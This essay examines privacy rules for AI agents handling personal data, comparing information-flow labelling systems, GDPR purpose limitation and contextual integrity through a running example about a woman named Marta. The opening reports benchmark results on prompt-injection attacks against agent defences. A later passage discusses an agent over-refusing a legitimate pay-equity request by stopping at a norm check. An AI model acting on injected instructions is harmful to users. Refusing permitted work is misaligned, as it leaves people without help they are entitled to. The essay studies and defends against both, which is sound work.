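| Set-up | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approvals | Attacks that succeeded, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 96% | 6.7 | 94% | 100% |
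| Strict fixed limits on files and network | 47% | 0 | 47% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 59% | 0% |

On a separate test of command-line tasks, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals than the set-up that allowed everything, but completed 68% of the tasks, compared with 78% for that set-up. Flowsh completed every run in which the data was all public or all trusted, but in tasks that mixed private with untrusted data, it completed 21 of 27 runs with someone to approve and only 6 of 27 without. An assistant that reads a mailbox and searches the web routinely works with that mixture.

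GAAP's losses were smaller. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent and 10% fewer AgentDyn tasks. In both tests, however, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure. Running the two benchmarks cost 2.9 times as much with GAAP as with the undefended agent, and an average task took 188 seconds instead of 28.

It also sends the user many permission requests. In a run of 100 tasks, remembering permissions cut the requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. One task early in the run needed 57 requests without the memory and 7 with it. Eighty of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20, which favours a system that remembers answers, so someone with more varied tasks would probably see more requests.

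The prompts help only if people read them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and reviewing them can become a habit. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Still, Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether label information helps real people decide. Their figures assume an ideal approver who refuses every action that an attack has influenced and allows all the others. The best argument for labels here is that people are more likely to read one prompt per task than seven.

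### Who writes the labels?

The standard objection is that these systems move the hard decisions to whoever writes the labels and exceptions. *SPA* (2026), which describes another such system, argues that the guarantees of designs with detailed records of origin and permission hold only if someone has written a correct and complete policy for each tool.

Labels are easy to get wrong. Costa and colleagues admit that people other than an email's sender and recipients may have seen it. Flowsh gives everything from one web address the same label, even on a site like GitHub, which holds material from millions of people.

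Exceptions are necessary because strict labels tend to spread, a problem known as label creep. Suppose the agent searches the mailbox for a free date for Marta's talk and comes across the surgery message. A cautious monitor treats everything the agent writes afterwards as partly derived from that message, so even a plain invitation may go only to the user. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents to test whether a better division of labour could prevent this. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped, as did letting agents pass results directly to the ones that needed them, but labels still spread in the best arrangement they could construct. The simulation used no language models and measured only how far labels spread, so it can't show how many real tasks would fail, but it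 suggests that any such system needs a way to relax a label.

Designers disagree about how to decide when to relax the restriction. Flowsh can let private data out if the agent has read only trusted material, on the assumption that the user must have intended it. If Marta's emails are marked as trusted, an agent that had read nothing else could forward her surgery message to anyone by mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that removing the exception would catch such mistakes but lead to more prompts. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* has a separate model decide. That model sees only the protected records and the proposed message, and clears the message if the two are unrelated. This brings back the model judgment that the monitor was meant to replace, though in a much smaller role.

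Defenders of labels have a fairly good reply to the objection about authorship. Stanley and colleagues expect volunteers to write the descriptions of each service and publish them for anyone to audit, as already happens with widely used security software. In their experience, a description takes minutes to write. Where none exists, GAAP treats everything a service has ever received as something it might return, so a missing description causes extra prompts rather than a leak. Kim and colleagues add that a system that requires only labels and simple limits leaves less room for error than one with its own policy language.

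The reply works well for services, because there are a limited number of them and each behaves much the same for everyone. It works less well for deciding whether to release a particular fact to a particular person. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting their agent ask the user to permanently lower the privacy label on a piece of data, because whether that is appropriate "is often highly dependent on the situation". Instead, they have the user approve each action. A description can record that an email service passes a message on to its recipient, but somebody still has to decide whether that recipient should get the message.

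## The case for judging by purpose

Supporters of a purpose rule think that whether someone may receive personal data should depend on what they will do with it. Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in 1981, made this a basic principle of data protection. European regulators have since applied it to shops, hospitals and government departments.

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, gave many worked examples in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The opinion isn't binding, and it interprets the directive that came before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but it is still the main official interpretation of the principle.

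### Why the use should count

People usually give out information for a reason, which affects how much they give. In one of the Working Party's examples, a doctor gives his wife the details of patients who have just left hospital, and she uses them to sell recuperative holidays through her travel agency. The doctor obtained the details properly, so a rule about how he got them would allow this, even though the patients told him about their health in order to be treated.

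People may hold information back if they can't rely on it being used only for the purpose they shared it for. The Working Party raises this worry about a photo-sharing site that promises to show pictures only to chosen friends, then two years later claims the right to use them for anything, including advertising. Users might start to censor what they post. Supporters of purpose rules fear this self-censorship among the people who supply information, much as the Supreme Court in *Florida Star* feared that liability would make newspapers censor themselves.

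The harm also tends to come from what someone does with the information. The Working Party compares two shops that study loyalty-card purchases and send customers offers. A department store uses software to work out which customers are pregnant, and a father learns that his teenage daughter is pregnant after the store sends a series of advertisements to the family home. A gardening chain offers a loyal customer 30% off a lawnmower just as her old one starts to fail. The Working Party finds a strong indication that the first use is unlawful and considers the second much less of a problem.

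A source rule would treat these shops the same, because both got their data from their own loyalty cards. A purpose rule based only on the name of the purpose would too, because both uses count as "marketing". But the gardening chain had explained its methods and let customers opt out of profiling, whereas the department store had kept its methods secret. For a purpose rule to work, an agent therefore has to consider what people expect and how the use affects them, as well as the stated purpose.

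Purpose rules are sometimes more permissive than source rules. Suppose a car manufacturer discovers a dangerous fault and asks the national vehicle registry for the current owners' details to recall the cars. A rule allowing only public information would block this if the registry were closed to the public. The Working Party thought the use was probably acceptable, since it protects the owners and the registry's contract forbids the manufacturer to use the details for marketing. Similarly, an agent scheduling Marta's talk could use the message about her surgery to avoid the weeks when she will be recovering, without mentioning the surgery to anyone.

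The most serious objection to a source rule is that it treats the invitation and the list of Marta's mornings the same way. A strict defender of the rule would leave any misuse of the list to the police, but by the time they act, the user already has her schedule and nobody can take it back.

### The legal test, step by step

Purpose limitation turns this argument into a procedure.

The organisation responsible for the data, which the law calls the controller, first has to state what it wants the data for. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, which Baker McKenzie (2019) quotes in a presentation on the subject, requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Each adjective adds a condition, according to the Article 29 Working Party:

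- A specified purpose is detailed enough to show which uses it covers. "Marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually fail without more detail.
- An explicit purpose is one that the controller's staff, the regulator and the people concerned would all understand in the same way.
- A legitimate purpose complies with the law as a whole. A shop that secretly gave bigger discounts to customers with Asian surnames would fail here, however clearly it had written the purpose down.

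The controller must settle all this by the time it collects the data. In simple cases it needn't write much. For example, someone who hires a local trader to install a heating system knows why the trader wants an address.

When the controller later wants to use the data for something else, it has to compare the new purpose with the original one. The two may differ, but the law forbids a new purpose that is incompatible with the original. The Working Party gives the example of a company that delivers boxes of organic vegetables. The company may obviously use a customer's address for each week's delivery. Sending her personalised offers for dairy products calls for some analysis. Secretly giving bigger discounts to customers with Windows computers than to those with Apple computers is almost certainly incompatible, because customers would find it unexpected and unfair.

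Article 6(4) governs the cases that need analysis. As printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), it applies when neither the person's consent nor a suitable law supports the new use. The controller must then consider five factors, which Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* summarises:

1. any link between the old purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
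3. the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health or criminal convictions;
4. the possible consequences for the person;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The list isn't exhaustive, and the article doesn't weight the factors. A strong safeguard can make up for a weak link between the purposes. The Working Party also warned that if regulators only checked whether the original wording covered a new use, lawyers would write ever broader purposes to allow for later uses. When a stated purpose doesn't match reality, it wanted regulators to work out the actual one from the facts and from what people could reasonably have expected.

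### Public information keeps its purpose

California exempts publicly available information from its privacy act, but the Article 29 Working Party interpreted European law as applying purpose limitation even to personal data that has become public.

The Working Party's example is close to what an agent might do. An acupuncturist's website carries testimonials from patients who have agreed to publish their names, contact details and medical conditions. A large online health-food business uses a crawler to find people who have publicly mentioned such conditions, adds them to a database and emails them advertisements. The Working Party concluded that this use seemed incompatible, even though the patients had chosen to make the data public, because they had published it to recommend a practitioner and it was about their health. It accepted that they may have understood that publishing was risky,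 but not that they had therefore agreed to an unrelated use.

The opinion describes a website where teenagers can plan and share runs, which keeps each route private by default. Users who want to post one publicly can read a warning not to map their home address. The warning doesn't help someone whose club posts her route and whose address is in a register that she can't leave. Her case is an objection to anyone who defends the source rule by pointing out that the site puts the responsibility on the person who posts.

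The two traditions differ most sharply over registers like that one. In *Cox*, the US Supreme Court reasoned that a state that opens a record must think publishing it serves the public. The Working Party asks whether the law required people to provide the data, and it wants a stricter assessment of any new use if they had little choice. I see no contradiction in opening a register to every buyer while closing it to stalkers, but this is difficult in practice because the people running the register can't see who is reading it.

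### The EU's omnibus and the UK's 2025 Act

Neither of two recent reforms has removed the test, though the British one changes how it applies to agents.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would treat reuse for research, archiving and statistics as compatible without applying the Article 6(4) factors. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026, in the press release *Digital rulebook*, that the member states had agreed their position. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing test applies until they finish.

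The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 8A to the British version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new article keeps five very similar factors and adds a list of uses that automatically count as compatible. These include research that meets certain conditions and uses that meet a condition in an annex, which ministers can extend by regulation. The article is stricter about data that a controller collected by consent. The controller can reuse most of that data only with fresh consent or under a narrow exception.

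The same article's definition of the original purpose, as the one for which "the controller collected the data", may matter more for agents. In the acupuncture example, the Working Party compared the health-food business's purpose with the patients' reasons for publishing. On a literal reading of the British text, the business both collected and used the testimonials for marketing, so there is no change of purpose to assess. The patients would have to rely on other parts of the law, such as the requirements of fairness and a legitimate purpose. An agent that gathers public pages for a new task is in the same position as the business.

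### Marta's three tasks under the five factors

The more protective reading is the useful one for an agent because it requires the agent to compare the user's task with the reason the information was available.

| Factor | Invite her to speak | Check that she owns the house | List where she will be each morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close: her employer posts the address for work contacts | Close: the register shows who owns what | Very weak: the club posts routes for its runners, and the register records ownership |
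| Context | She would expect such emails | A seller expects buyers to check | She would not expect anyone to combine the two |
| Nature of the data | Work contact details | Ownership record that the law required | Her home and her movements |
| Consequences | An email she can ignore | A safer sale | A stranger can wait for her |
| Safeguards | One message, to her alone | Only the owner's name goes to the user | None |

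The invitation and the ownership check easily pass the test, but the list fails on every factor. The test also distinguishes between cases that a flat ban on such lists would treat the same. A friend who wants to join Marta on Saturday needs the meeting point and the time, which the club published for that purpose. He doesn't need her address or the rest of her schedule, so the agent can help him without compiling the list.

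The purpose is obvious in most tasks, which partly answers the complaint that a purpose rule makes people justify their reading. Someone who asks an agent to write an invitation doesn't have to explain why they want an email address. The agent would need to ask only when the task doesn't make the purpose clear and the result could hurt someone. The answer may be false, which is a separate weakness of purpose rules.

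Using the test this way goes further than the law. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so a man who asks his own agent for the list may not be breaking it. The GDPR also tells member states to make exemptions for journalism. An agent would need a similar exemption, because a reporter who checks whether a minister was really at home on a certain morning would do badly on several of the five factors.

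### Purposes that a database can check

Computer scientists tried to automate purpose limitation long before language models could interpret requests. In 2002 Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM proposed "Hippocratic databases", which store the purposes for which each kind of data may be used and require every query to be labelled with a purpose. In their example, an online bookseller needs a customer's address to deliver an order and her purchase history to recommend books. If she has declined recommendations, the database omits her record from queries made for that purpose but still includes it in delivery queries.

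Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li worked out the matching rule in more detail in 2008. They arrange purposes in a tree, with broad ones above narrow ones. Each piece of data carries a set *A* of allowed purposes and a set *P* of prohibited ones. A request with purpose *p* succeeds only if

*p* ∈ *A*↓ and *p* ∉ *P*↕

Here *A*↓ means the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, and *P*↕ means the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them.

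Suppose the purpose "contact" includes "work contact" and "marketing", and "marketing" includes "email marketing". Marta's work address allows "contact" and prohibits "marketing". A request for "work contact" succeeds and one for "email marketing" fails. A request for just "contact" also fails, because it might include marketing. So a vague request gets less access than a precise one. Vagueness does help whoever labels the data, though, because an item that allows "any purpose" and prohibits nothing is open to every request.

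Purpose labels can also catch something that reader labels missed. Public facts stay public when an agent combines them, because everyone may read each part. But two public facts can have different purposes. If the register entry allows only "ownership checks" and the route allows only "club runs", and a result may serve only the purposes that all its parts share, then

{ownership checks} ∩ {club runs} = ∅

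and the agent can't use the list of Marta's mornings for anything. Nobody had to foresee that particular combination. The drawback is that the rule would block harmless combinations too, such as the bus directions to Saturday's run.

In Byun and Li's design, users state their purpose and the system checks whether their role permits it, so a shipping clerk can't claim a marketing purpose. That suits a company with fixed jobs and a few hundred known purposes. An agent on the open web handles pages without purpose labels and users without roles, so a model would have to guess both the allowed purpose and the requested one before the system could apply its exact matching rule.

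### What regulators ask of agents

Two regulators published guidance on agents in early 2026, and both treat purpose as something to build into the system from the start.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the more detailed guidance in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It is especially concerned with memory. At one extreme, an agent puts everything it learns into a single store and decides for itself what to use. At the other, the organisation divides the memory by activity, then by case, then by user. The AEPD accepts compromises between the two, but wants memory separated at least by activity. For example, if a user gives the agent a password for one purpose, the agent shouldn't be able to find it when a different task needs a password.

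When several activities share one language model, its logs may combine prompts and inferences from all of them into the profile that the divided memory was meant to prevent. Yet the AEPD also values logs because they let people trace what an agent did.

It also warns that a small error early in a task can lead an agent to plan steps that don't serve the purpose, gather too much data or infer new and sensitive facts about someone. Preventing this starts with how the task is designed. For example, to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, an agent could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list, which would expose the other guests' data.

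The January 2026 report from the ICO, the UK regulator, asks organisations to set a purpose for each stage of developing and using an agent. The ICO expects that more capable agents may reuse information collected for another purpose, or look for new information without the person's knowledge. The people it consulted disagreed about how much access to give agents. Some wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see for a given purpose, and perhaps to allow more access once it had proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start, because context makes an agent more useful.

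Both documents are written for organisations, and the AEPD expressly excludes agents that people use at home. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, as it fails to deal adequately with agents that carry personal data between someone's private and professional life.

### Does a general assistant have a purpose?

A purpose rule needs an original purpose to compare with the new use, and an open-ended agent may not have one. Someone who connects an assistant to his mailbox, calendar and files usually wants it to help with whatever comes up. Somebody has to guess at any narrower purpose, but if the purpose is just "helping the user", every later use is compatible with it, including the list of Marta's mornings.

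Purpose limitation was hard to apply consistently even before AI agents. The Working Party acknowledged that countries used different tests under the old directive. Belgium sometimes asked what people could reasonably expect, Germany and the Netherlands balanced interests, and the UK and Greece tied the question to fairness and transparency. Some of the Working Party's own examples have no clear answer. It called one case borderline, in which a council's housing department wanted to search grant applications for overcrowded buildings that might lack fire precautions. If regulators can't settle such a case with time to think, an agent that has to decide in seconds will sometimes get it wrong.

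The best reply is to attach the purpose to the task instead of the assistant. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish choosing a goal, which only the human user does, from choosing the means, which the user leaves to the agent. The task therefore still has a purpose when the agent plans its own searches. "Invite Marta to speak" is specific, even if the same assistant booked a flight a minute earlier. The AEPD similarly insists that using an agent "is not a purpose in itself". A task can also contain smaller purposes, much as the Working Party divides a claim for a social benefit into checking the applicant's identity, checking eligibility and consulting other agencies' records.

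European law already treats a purpose broad enough to cover everything as defective. Declaring one doesn't give a controller the right to do anything it likes, because a regulator can reconstruct the real purpose from the facts. This works well in an investigation, where there is time and evidence, but is less helpful to an agent in the middle of a task. A developer could still apply the principle by having the agent treat a vague purpose as a reason to use less information.

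Reed and colleagues think an organisation can't escape responsibility under the GDPR by saying that its agent arrived at a new purpose alone, because deciding to use such an agent is itself a decision about the purposes and means of processing. The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after its scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the country's data protection authority rejected the argument. Reed and colleagues add that regulators seldom punish isolated failures harshly when an organisation has sensible controls, so the duty is less absolute in practice than on paper. Even when it is clear who is responsible, the agent still has to work out which uses are compatible.

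These replies work well for tasks with an end, but less well for standing instructions such as "before each meeting, tell me anything useful about the person", where the user's own goal is vague. If the next meeting is with Marta, the agent could reasonably bring up her job, her last email or her surgery. A developer could treat each meeting as a separate purpose and confine the surgery message to the conversation it came from, as the AEPD's divided memory would. That would protect Marta, but it would make the assistant less helpful to the user, who would notice the loss.

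## Contextual integrity: does the flow fit its setting?

Confining the surgery message to the conversation it came from is close to Helen Nissenbaum's general view of privacy. Under her theory, contextual integrity, a flow of information must follow the norms of its setting, but nobody has to declare a purpose first. That suits an agent on the open web. Marta's running club, for example, never wrote down why it posts its routes, but any member could say who the posts are for.

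### Privacy in public

The theory began as an answer to the claim that people have no privacy in what they do openly. *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) discusses a CD-ROM that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in 1990. It would have held the names, addresses, incomes and buying tendencies of about 120 million people in the United States. The companies cancelled it after some 30,000 letters of protest, but insisted it would not have violated anyone's privacy, because they were using only information from the public domain.

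Nissenbaum calls this kind of defence the "knock-down" argument. Its proponents hold that people who expose a fact about themselves can't take it back, and that stopping anyone else from noticing, repeating or profiting from it would restrict that person's freedom. She replies that the argument is vague about what people have agreed to. A shopper accepts that other customers will see what is in her trolley, but she hasn't agreed to let someone record it, sell the record and combine it with other records to predict and influence what she does. Nissenbaum points out that the law already separates exposing something from giving up control of it, since patents and copyright let people publish their work and keep rights over it.

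People's reactions also seem to depend more on the setting than on how sensitive the facts are. Patients tell doctors intimate things without feeling they have lost privacy, yet customers resented the electronics chain Radio Shack for asking their name and address when they paid in cash. Nissenbaum concludes that each relationship has explicit and implicit norms about what information suits it, and that contextual integrity is intact as long as people respect those norms.

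One of her cases is close to Marta's. The man who murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer had traced her through drivers' records, and people were indignant about how he had found her as well as about the murder. Congress then restricted the sale of such records. Drivers had given the state their addresses so they could drive, but the killer had used the records to find Schaeffer's home.

### The five parameters

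Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the idea into a fuller theory. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that different spheres of life have their own standards of justice. The article describes norms of appropriateness, which cover what is fitting to reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution, which cover where the information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, quotes Nissenbaum's central claim that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow", so such norms apply even to a walk through a public park.

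In her later work, including the 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, she describes both flows and norms with five parameters. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets them out as follows:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent", "required by law" or "sold".

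Contextual integrity describes the sender, recipient and subject by their roles, such as doctor, patient or customer. These roles come from the setting, which Nissenbaum also calls a context. A context is a part of social life, such as healthcare or education, with its own activities and aims. It isn't a place, so two nurses who discuss a house sale in a hospital corridor are not exchanging medical information.

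All five parameters need a value, because changing one can change the verdict. Passers-by can be seen by the people they watch. A street camera removes that reciprocity, which is a transmission principle, even if it records only what any passer-by could see, as its defenders often say. When Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data gathered by Facebook, people objected both to the missing consent and to the consultancy as a recipient. The same method weakens the claim that an agent reading a page does only what any person could do. The club's posts normally reach runners deciding whether to turn up, but an agent may deliver them to someone with quite different plans.

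### When a flow breaks a norm

To apply the theory, an analyst first describes the flow with the five parameters and compares it with the norms of its setting. A mismatch is a violation on its face. If the analysis always ended there, though, no new practice could be acceptable, however useful, and nobody could criticise an old norm.

So Nissenbaum adds an evaluation that compares the new practice with the norm it breaks. The comparison covers the interests of the people affected, then wider ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and finally the aims of the setting.

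Her healthcare example shows why she includes the setting's aims. Employers would like to know which applicants are ill, which the applicants would rather keep private. Weighing these interests against each other leads to endless argument. But patients who fear that employers will find out may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which harms their own health and that of people they infect. The flow of information to employers therefore undermines the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can support reporting an infectious disease to public health officials even if the patient objects.

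### Where purpose comes in

Purpose limitation was already part of data protection law when Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, and her theory isn't simply another purpose rule. It takes purpose into account in two ways, although purpose isn't one of its five parameters. First, a transmission principle can specify a purpose, as when a patient's records may go to a specialist only for treatment. Second, the theory's evaluation depends on the aims of the setting. Nissenbaum (2013), in *Contextual Integrity*, describes the ideal as respect for norms that promote the "ends, purpose, and values" of their context. These purposes belong to the setting, such as healthcare or friendship, and may differ from those of the person who wants the data.

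The theory also depends on source, because the sender is one of its parameters and the norm comes from the original setting. The user might have learned about Marta's surgery from Marta, from a gossiping hospital clerk or from her public blog. The agent might read the same sentence in each case, but different norms would apply. An agent therefore can't apply the theory if it doesn't keep track of where its information came from.

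That is why neither "it was public" nor "it is for a good purpose" is enough to justify using personal data. The first describes at most how the information was available, and both leave out who is now receiving it and on what terms. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* gives an example in which an online shop needs a customer's address to deliver her order, but the person asking for it works in the shop's marketing team and is the wrong recipient. In another version, the person asking works for a courier firm but is only chatting with her about which laptop to buy, so the role that would entitle him to her address elsewhere does not entitle him to it in that conversation.

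Nissenbaum also argues that privacy is not the same as data minimisation. Under her theory, an agent does not improve privacy by withholding facts that the setting's norms allow it to share, even if it could do the task without them.

A purpose rule covers how data is used, which is not one of contextual integrity's five parameters. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth, because American health and financial privacy rules refer to it so often. In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded. She worries that a company can get another company's data by taking over that company, even where a transfer between the two would have been restricted or forbidden.

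Agents constantly raise the same problem. Suppose the user's agent reads the surgery message to pick a date for Marta's talk and tells nobody about the surgery. The message was already in the user's mailbox, so no new person learns anything, and a norm about flows has little to apply to. (It would apply if the company that runs the model counted as a recipient, as it does in GAAP, the system that asks the user before each disclosure.) A purpose rule can assess this use directly, which is a considerable advantage when an assistant stores and reuses a lot of data.

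### A norm written in logic

Datta had by then helped to write part of the theory in a form that software can check. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, treats a norm as a formula about who sends what information to whom, whom the information is about, and what has happened before or must happen afterwards.

A rule she quotes from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, makes a good example. A hospital or other covered organisation may give a patient's psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved it beforehand. In simplified notation:

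hospital(*h*) ∧ patient(*p*) ∧ send(*h*, *p*, notes about *p*) → Earlier(approve(psychiatrist of *p*))

The symbol ∧ means "and", the arrow means "only if", and "Earlier" means that the event in brackets happened before the message. The hospital *h* is the sender. The patient *p* is both recipient and subject, the notes are the type of information, and the psychiatrist's approval is the transmission principle. The formula does not include the patient's reason for wanting the notes, however good that reason might be.

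This is a negative norm, which means it forbids some messages and doesn't authorise any. Barth and colleagues also use positive norms, which permit messages, such as those that send patients their own health records. A message passes if it satisfies every negative norm that applies and at least one positive norm. The formal version is therefore stricter than Nissenbaum's own wording, under which a flow is also acceptable if it doesn't contravene a norm. The difference hardly matters in a hospital, which has rules for nearly everything, but it matters a great deal in a setting with no settled norms, where the formal version blocks every message and Nissenbaum's wording allows them all.

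Because norms can refer to the past and the future, the formulas use temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. Standard procedures for that logic can check whether a series of messages complies. The check is exact, but its result can be wrong if the facts supplied are wrong. *AI for Privacy*, a set of course slides by Kafalı (2017), gives the norm that physicians should not disclose patient information to outsiders, except to family members in an emergency. The software can apply the exception instantly once someone has specified what counts as an emergency and recorded that one is under way.

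The logic covers the norm check but not the evaluation, and it takes the norms as given. *Privacy Conductor* observes that HIPAA may limit who can see clinical records but not settle which nurse may open a particular patient's file, so somebody at the clinic has to decide. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, tried to get norms from the public instead. They gathered people's privacy expectations and translated them into Datalog, a logic language for databases, so that software could check flows against them.

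### Marta's tasks in five parameters

| | Invite her to speak | Check that she owns the house | List where she will be each morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marta | Marta | Marta |
| Sender | Her employer | The property register | Her running club and the register |
| Recipient | Someone organising a talk | Someone buying her house | A man with no role in her life |
| Type of information | Work email address | Name of the owner | Her whereabouts at set times |
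| Transmission principle | Published for work contacts | Open by law, for checks on ownership | Routes posted for runners, address registered by law |
| Norm check | Fits | Fits | Breaks the norms of both settings |

The list still has to go through the evaluation, and it does badly there. The man gains, but Marta loses some of her safety and some of her freedom to move about without a stranger knowing where she is. The list also works against the club's purpose in posting its routes, which is to let people run together. Members would stop posting if they learned that strangers were using the routes to track them. The man's gain doesn't come close to outweighing these harms.

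These verdicts match those of the five legal factors, but they depend more on the type of information. Under the reader labels described earlier, a combination of public facts stayed public. Here, "where Marta will be each morning" is a different type of information from an address or a route, so it needs its own norm. Nissenbaum illustrates the problem with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest tells the guests at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Each remark is harmless alone, but together they reveal that the guest admitted a murder. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the separate facts are enough to govern the conclusion, and in this case they clearly aren't.

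Contextual integrity also gives a sensible result for the surgery message. The agent may mention the surgery to Marta, who told the user about it herself, but telling the other speakers would break a confidence.

If Marta's coach were asking for the list, the verdict on her training times would change, since runners normally share those with their coaches. Her address from the register would still be out of place. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the recipient's role, which an agent usually knows only from what the user says.

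### When nobody agrees on the setting

Before anyone can look up a norm, they have to decide which setting a flow belongs to. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that judges would often be unable to decide this. Nissenbaum compares a search engine to a public library, where readers expect to do research without anyone passing on their borrowing history. Google would probably answer that its users are customers, or an audience it offers to advertisers. The advertisers and the websites in the results would each describe the setting differently again. Each of these descriptions is partly accurate and brings different norms.

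Diamantis doesn't think the evaluation would solve the judge's problem. It adds freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values, whose meanings people dispute, and the theory doesn't rank them. A company that never disclosed what it was doing has clearly broken a consent rule. Diamantis says there may be no such clear cases under contextual integrity, because somebody can always point to a value that the flow promotes.

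That seems overstated, because a priest who repeats a confession to a stranger clearly violates the norms of the setting under any plausible description of it. Part of the objection concerns courts, where a rich company can pay for the better argument. Diamantis also acknowledges that every rival theory may be worse. But the point about competing descriptions is sound.

Contextual integrity can still help with practices so new that no older one resembles them. Nissenbaum says the analyst can skip the comparison, map the flow with the five parameters and then evaluate it by interests, values and aims. But the verdict then depends entirely on that evaluation, which is where Diamantis expects the most disagreement.

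People haven't had AI agents long enough to agree on which norms apply to them. When Marta writes to a friend whose agent reads his mail, the agent could be like a secretary who opens the post, in which case reading her message breaks no norm. Or it could be like a stranger reading over his shoulder, which would break one.

A model that has to decide alone in a few seconds will often adopt one description of the setting without considering others, and the user's wording will influence which one. The developer's default then matters more than the model's reasoning. Under the logic of Barth and colleagues, an agent would refuse whatever no norm permits, including many harmless new requests. Under Nissenbaum's looser wording, it would go ahead whenever it couldn't find a norm against a request. A sensible compromise would be to go ahead unless the result could seriously hurt the person the data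 describes. Most requests don't need this compromise, because hardly anyone disputes what a source such as a staff page is for.

### Favouring what people already do

Nissenbaum accepts that her theory is conservative, since it favors established norms unless the evaluation goes against them. She gives them this preference because they usually represent a compromise that a society has reached among many interests. She expects critical theorists to call this naive and reply that practices last because they suit the powerful. She hopes the evaluation will expose bad norms as well as protect good ones.

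Nissenbaum had noted a related danger in her 1998 paper. If norms were nothing more than custom, surveillance would become acceptable as soon as people got used to it. In a case about police who had looked into a man's greenhouse from a helicopter, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court reasoned that people can't expect privacy from observation at heights where the public regularly flies. By that reasoning, each new technology weakens the expectation of privacy it violates. So Nissenbaum argued that at least some norms must protect something valuable in itself. She drew on the philosopher James Rachels, who held that people need to control who knows what about them to have different kinds of relationships with friends, employers and doctors.

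Diamantis expects the erosion to happen anyway. A company that loses in court can change its practice slightly and try again. Once it wins, it can continue until the practice is normal, at which point the practice counts as an established norm under the theory. Diamantis also cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis built on general norms can overlook vulnerable people. If Marta were hiding from a violent former partner, following the ordinary norm about work addresses might not keep her safe, and an agent that knew only the norm would be unaware of the danger.

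The bias towards existing practice could be worse in a language model, because the model learns what people commonly do from the text it is trained on. Websites that sell home addresses are common, and a model that treated common practices as proper could approve Marta's list because such profiles are easy to buy.

The bias can also make an agent refuse too much. Nissenbaum gives the example of a norm against asking co-workers about their salaries. Suppose an employee wants an agent's help to collect her colleagues' pay figures because she suspects that the company pays women less. Her request breaks the norm, so an agent that stopped at the norm check would refuse. But the evaluation might well favour her, since secrecy about pay can hide the unfairness she suspects.

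A current model can write out an evaluation of interests, values and aims in seconds, but nobody has given it the authority to overrule a norm, and a model used by millions of people would repeat any mistake in every similar case. It would be safer for the model to overrule a norm only where the likely harm is small, or where its developer has considered that kind of case beforehand. A developer might consider pay comparisons in advance, for example, since they are a familiar subject covered by plenty of law.

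### How researchers use the theory on language models

Much research on privacy in language models now refers to contextual integrity. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, examined nine such projects and found that most used its vocabulary without applying the theory. Seven described flows with all five parameters, but all nine replaced norms with something easier to obtain, such as statutes, company policies or survey answers. None carried out the evaluation or mentioned it. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others measured leaks of sensitive data, legal compliance or how little the system shared.

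Laws and surveys can give wrong answers when used in place of a setting's norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Surveys record what individuals would prefer, and many people might dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, although it serves the purposes of healthcare.

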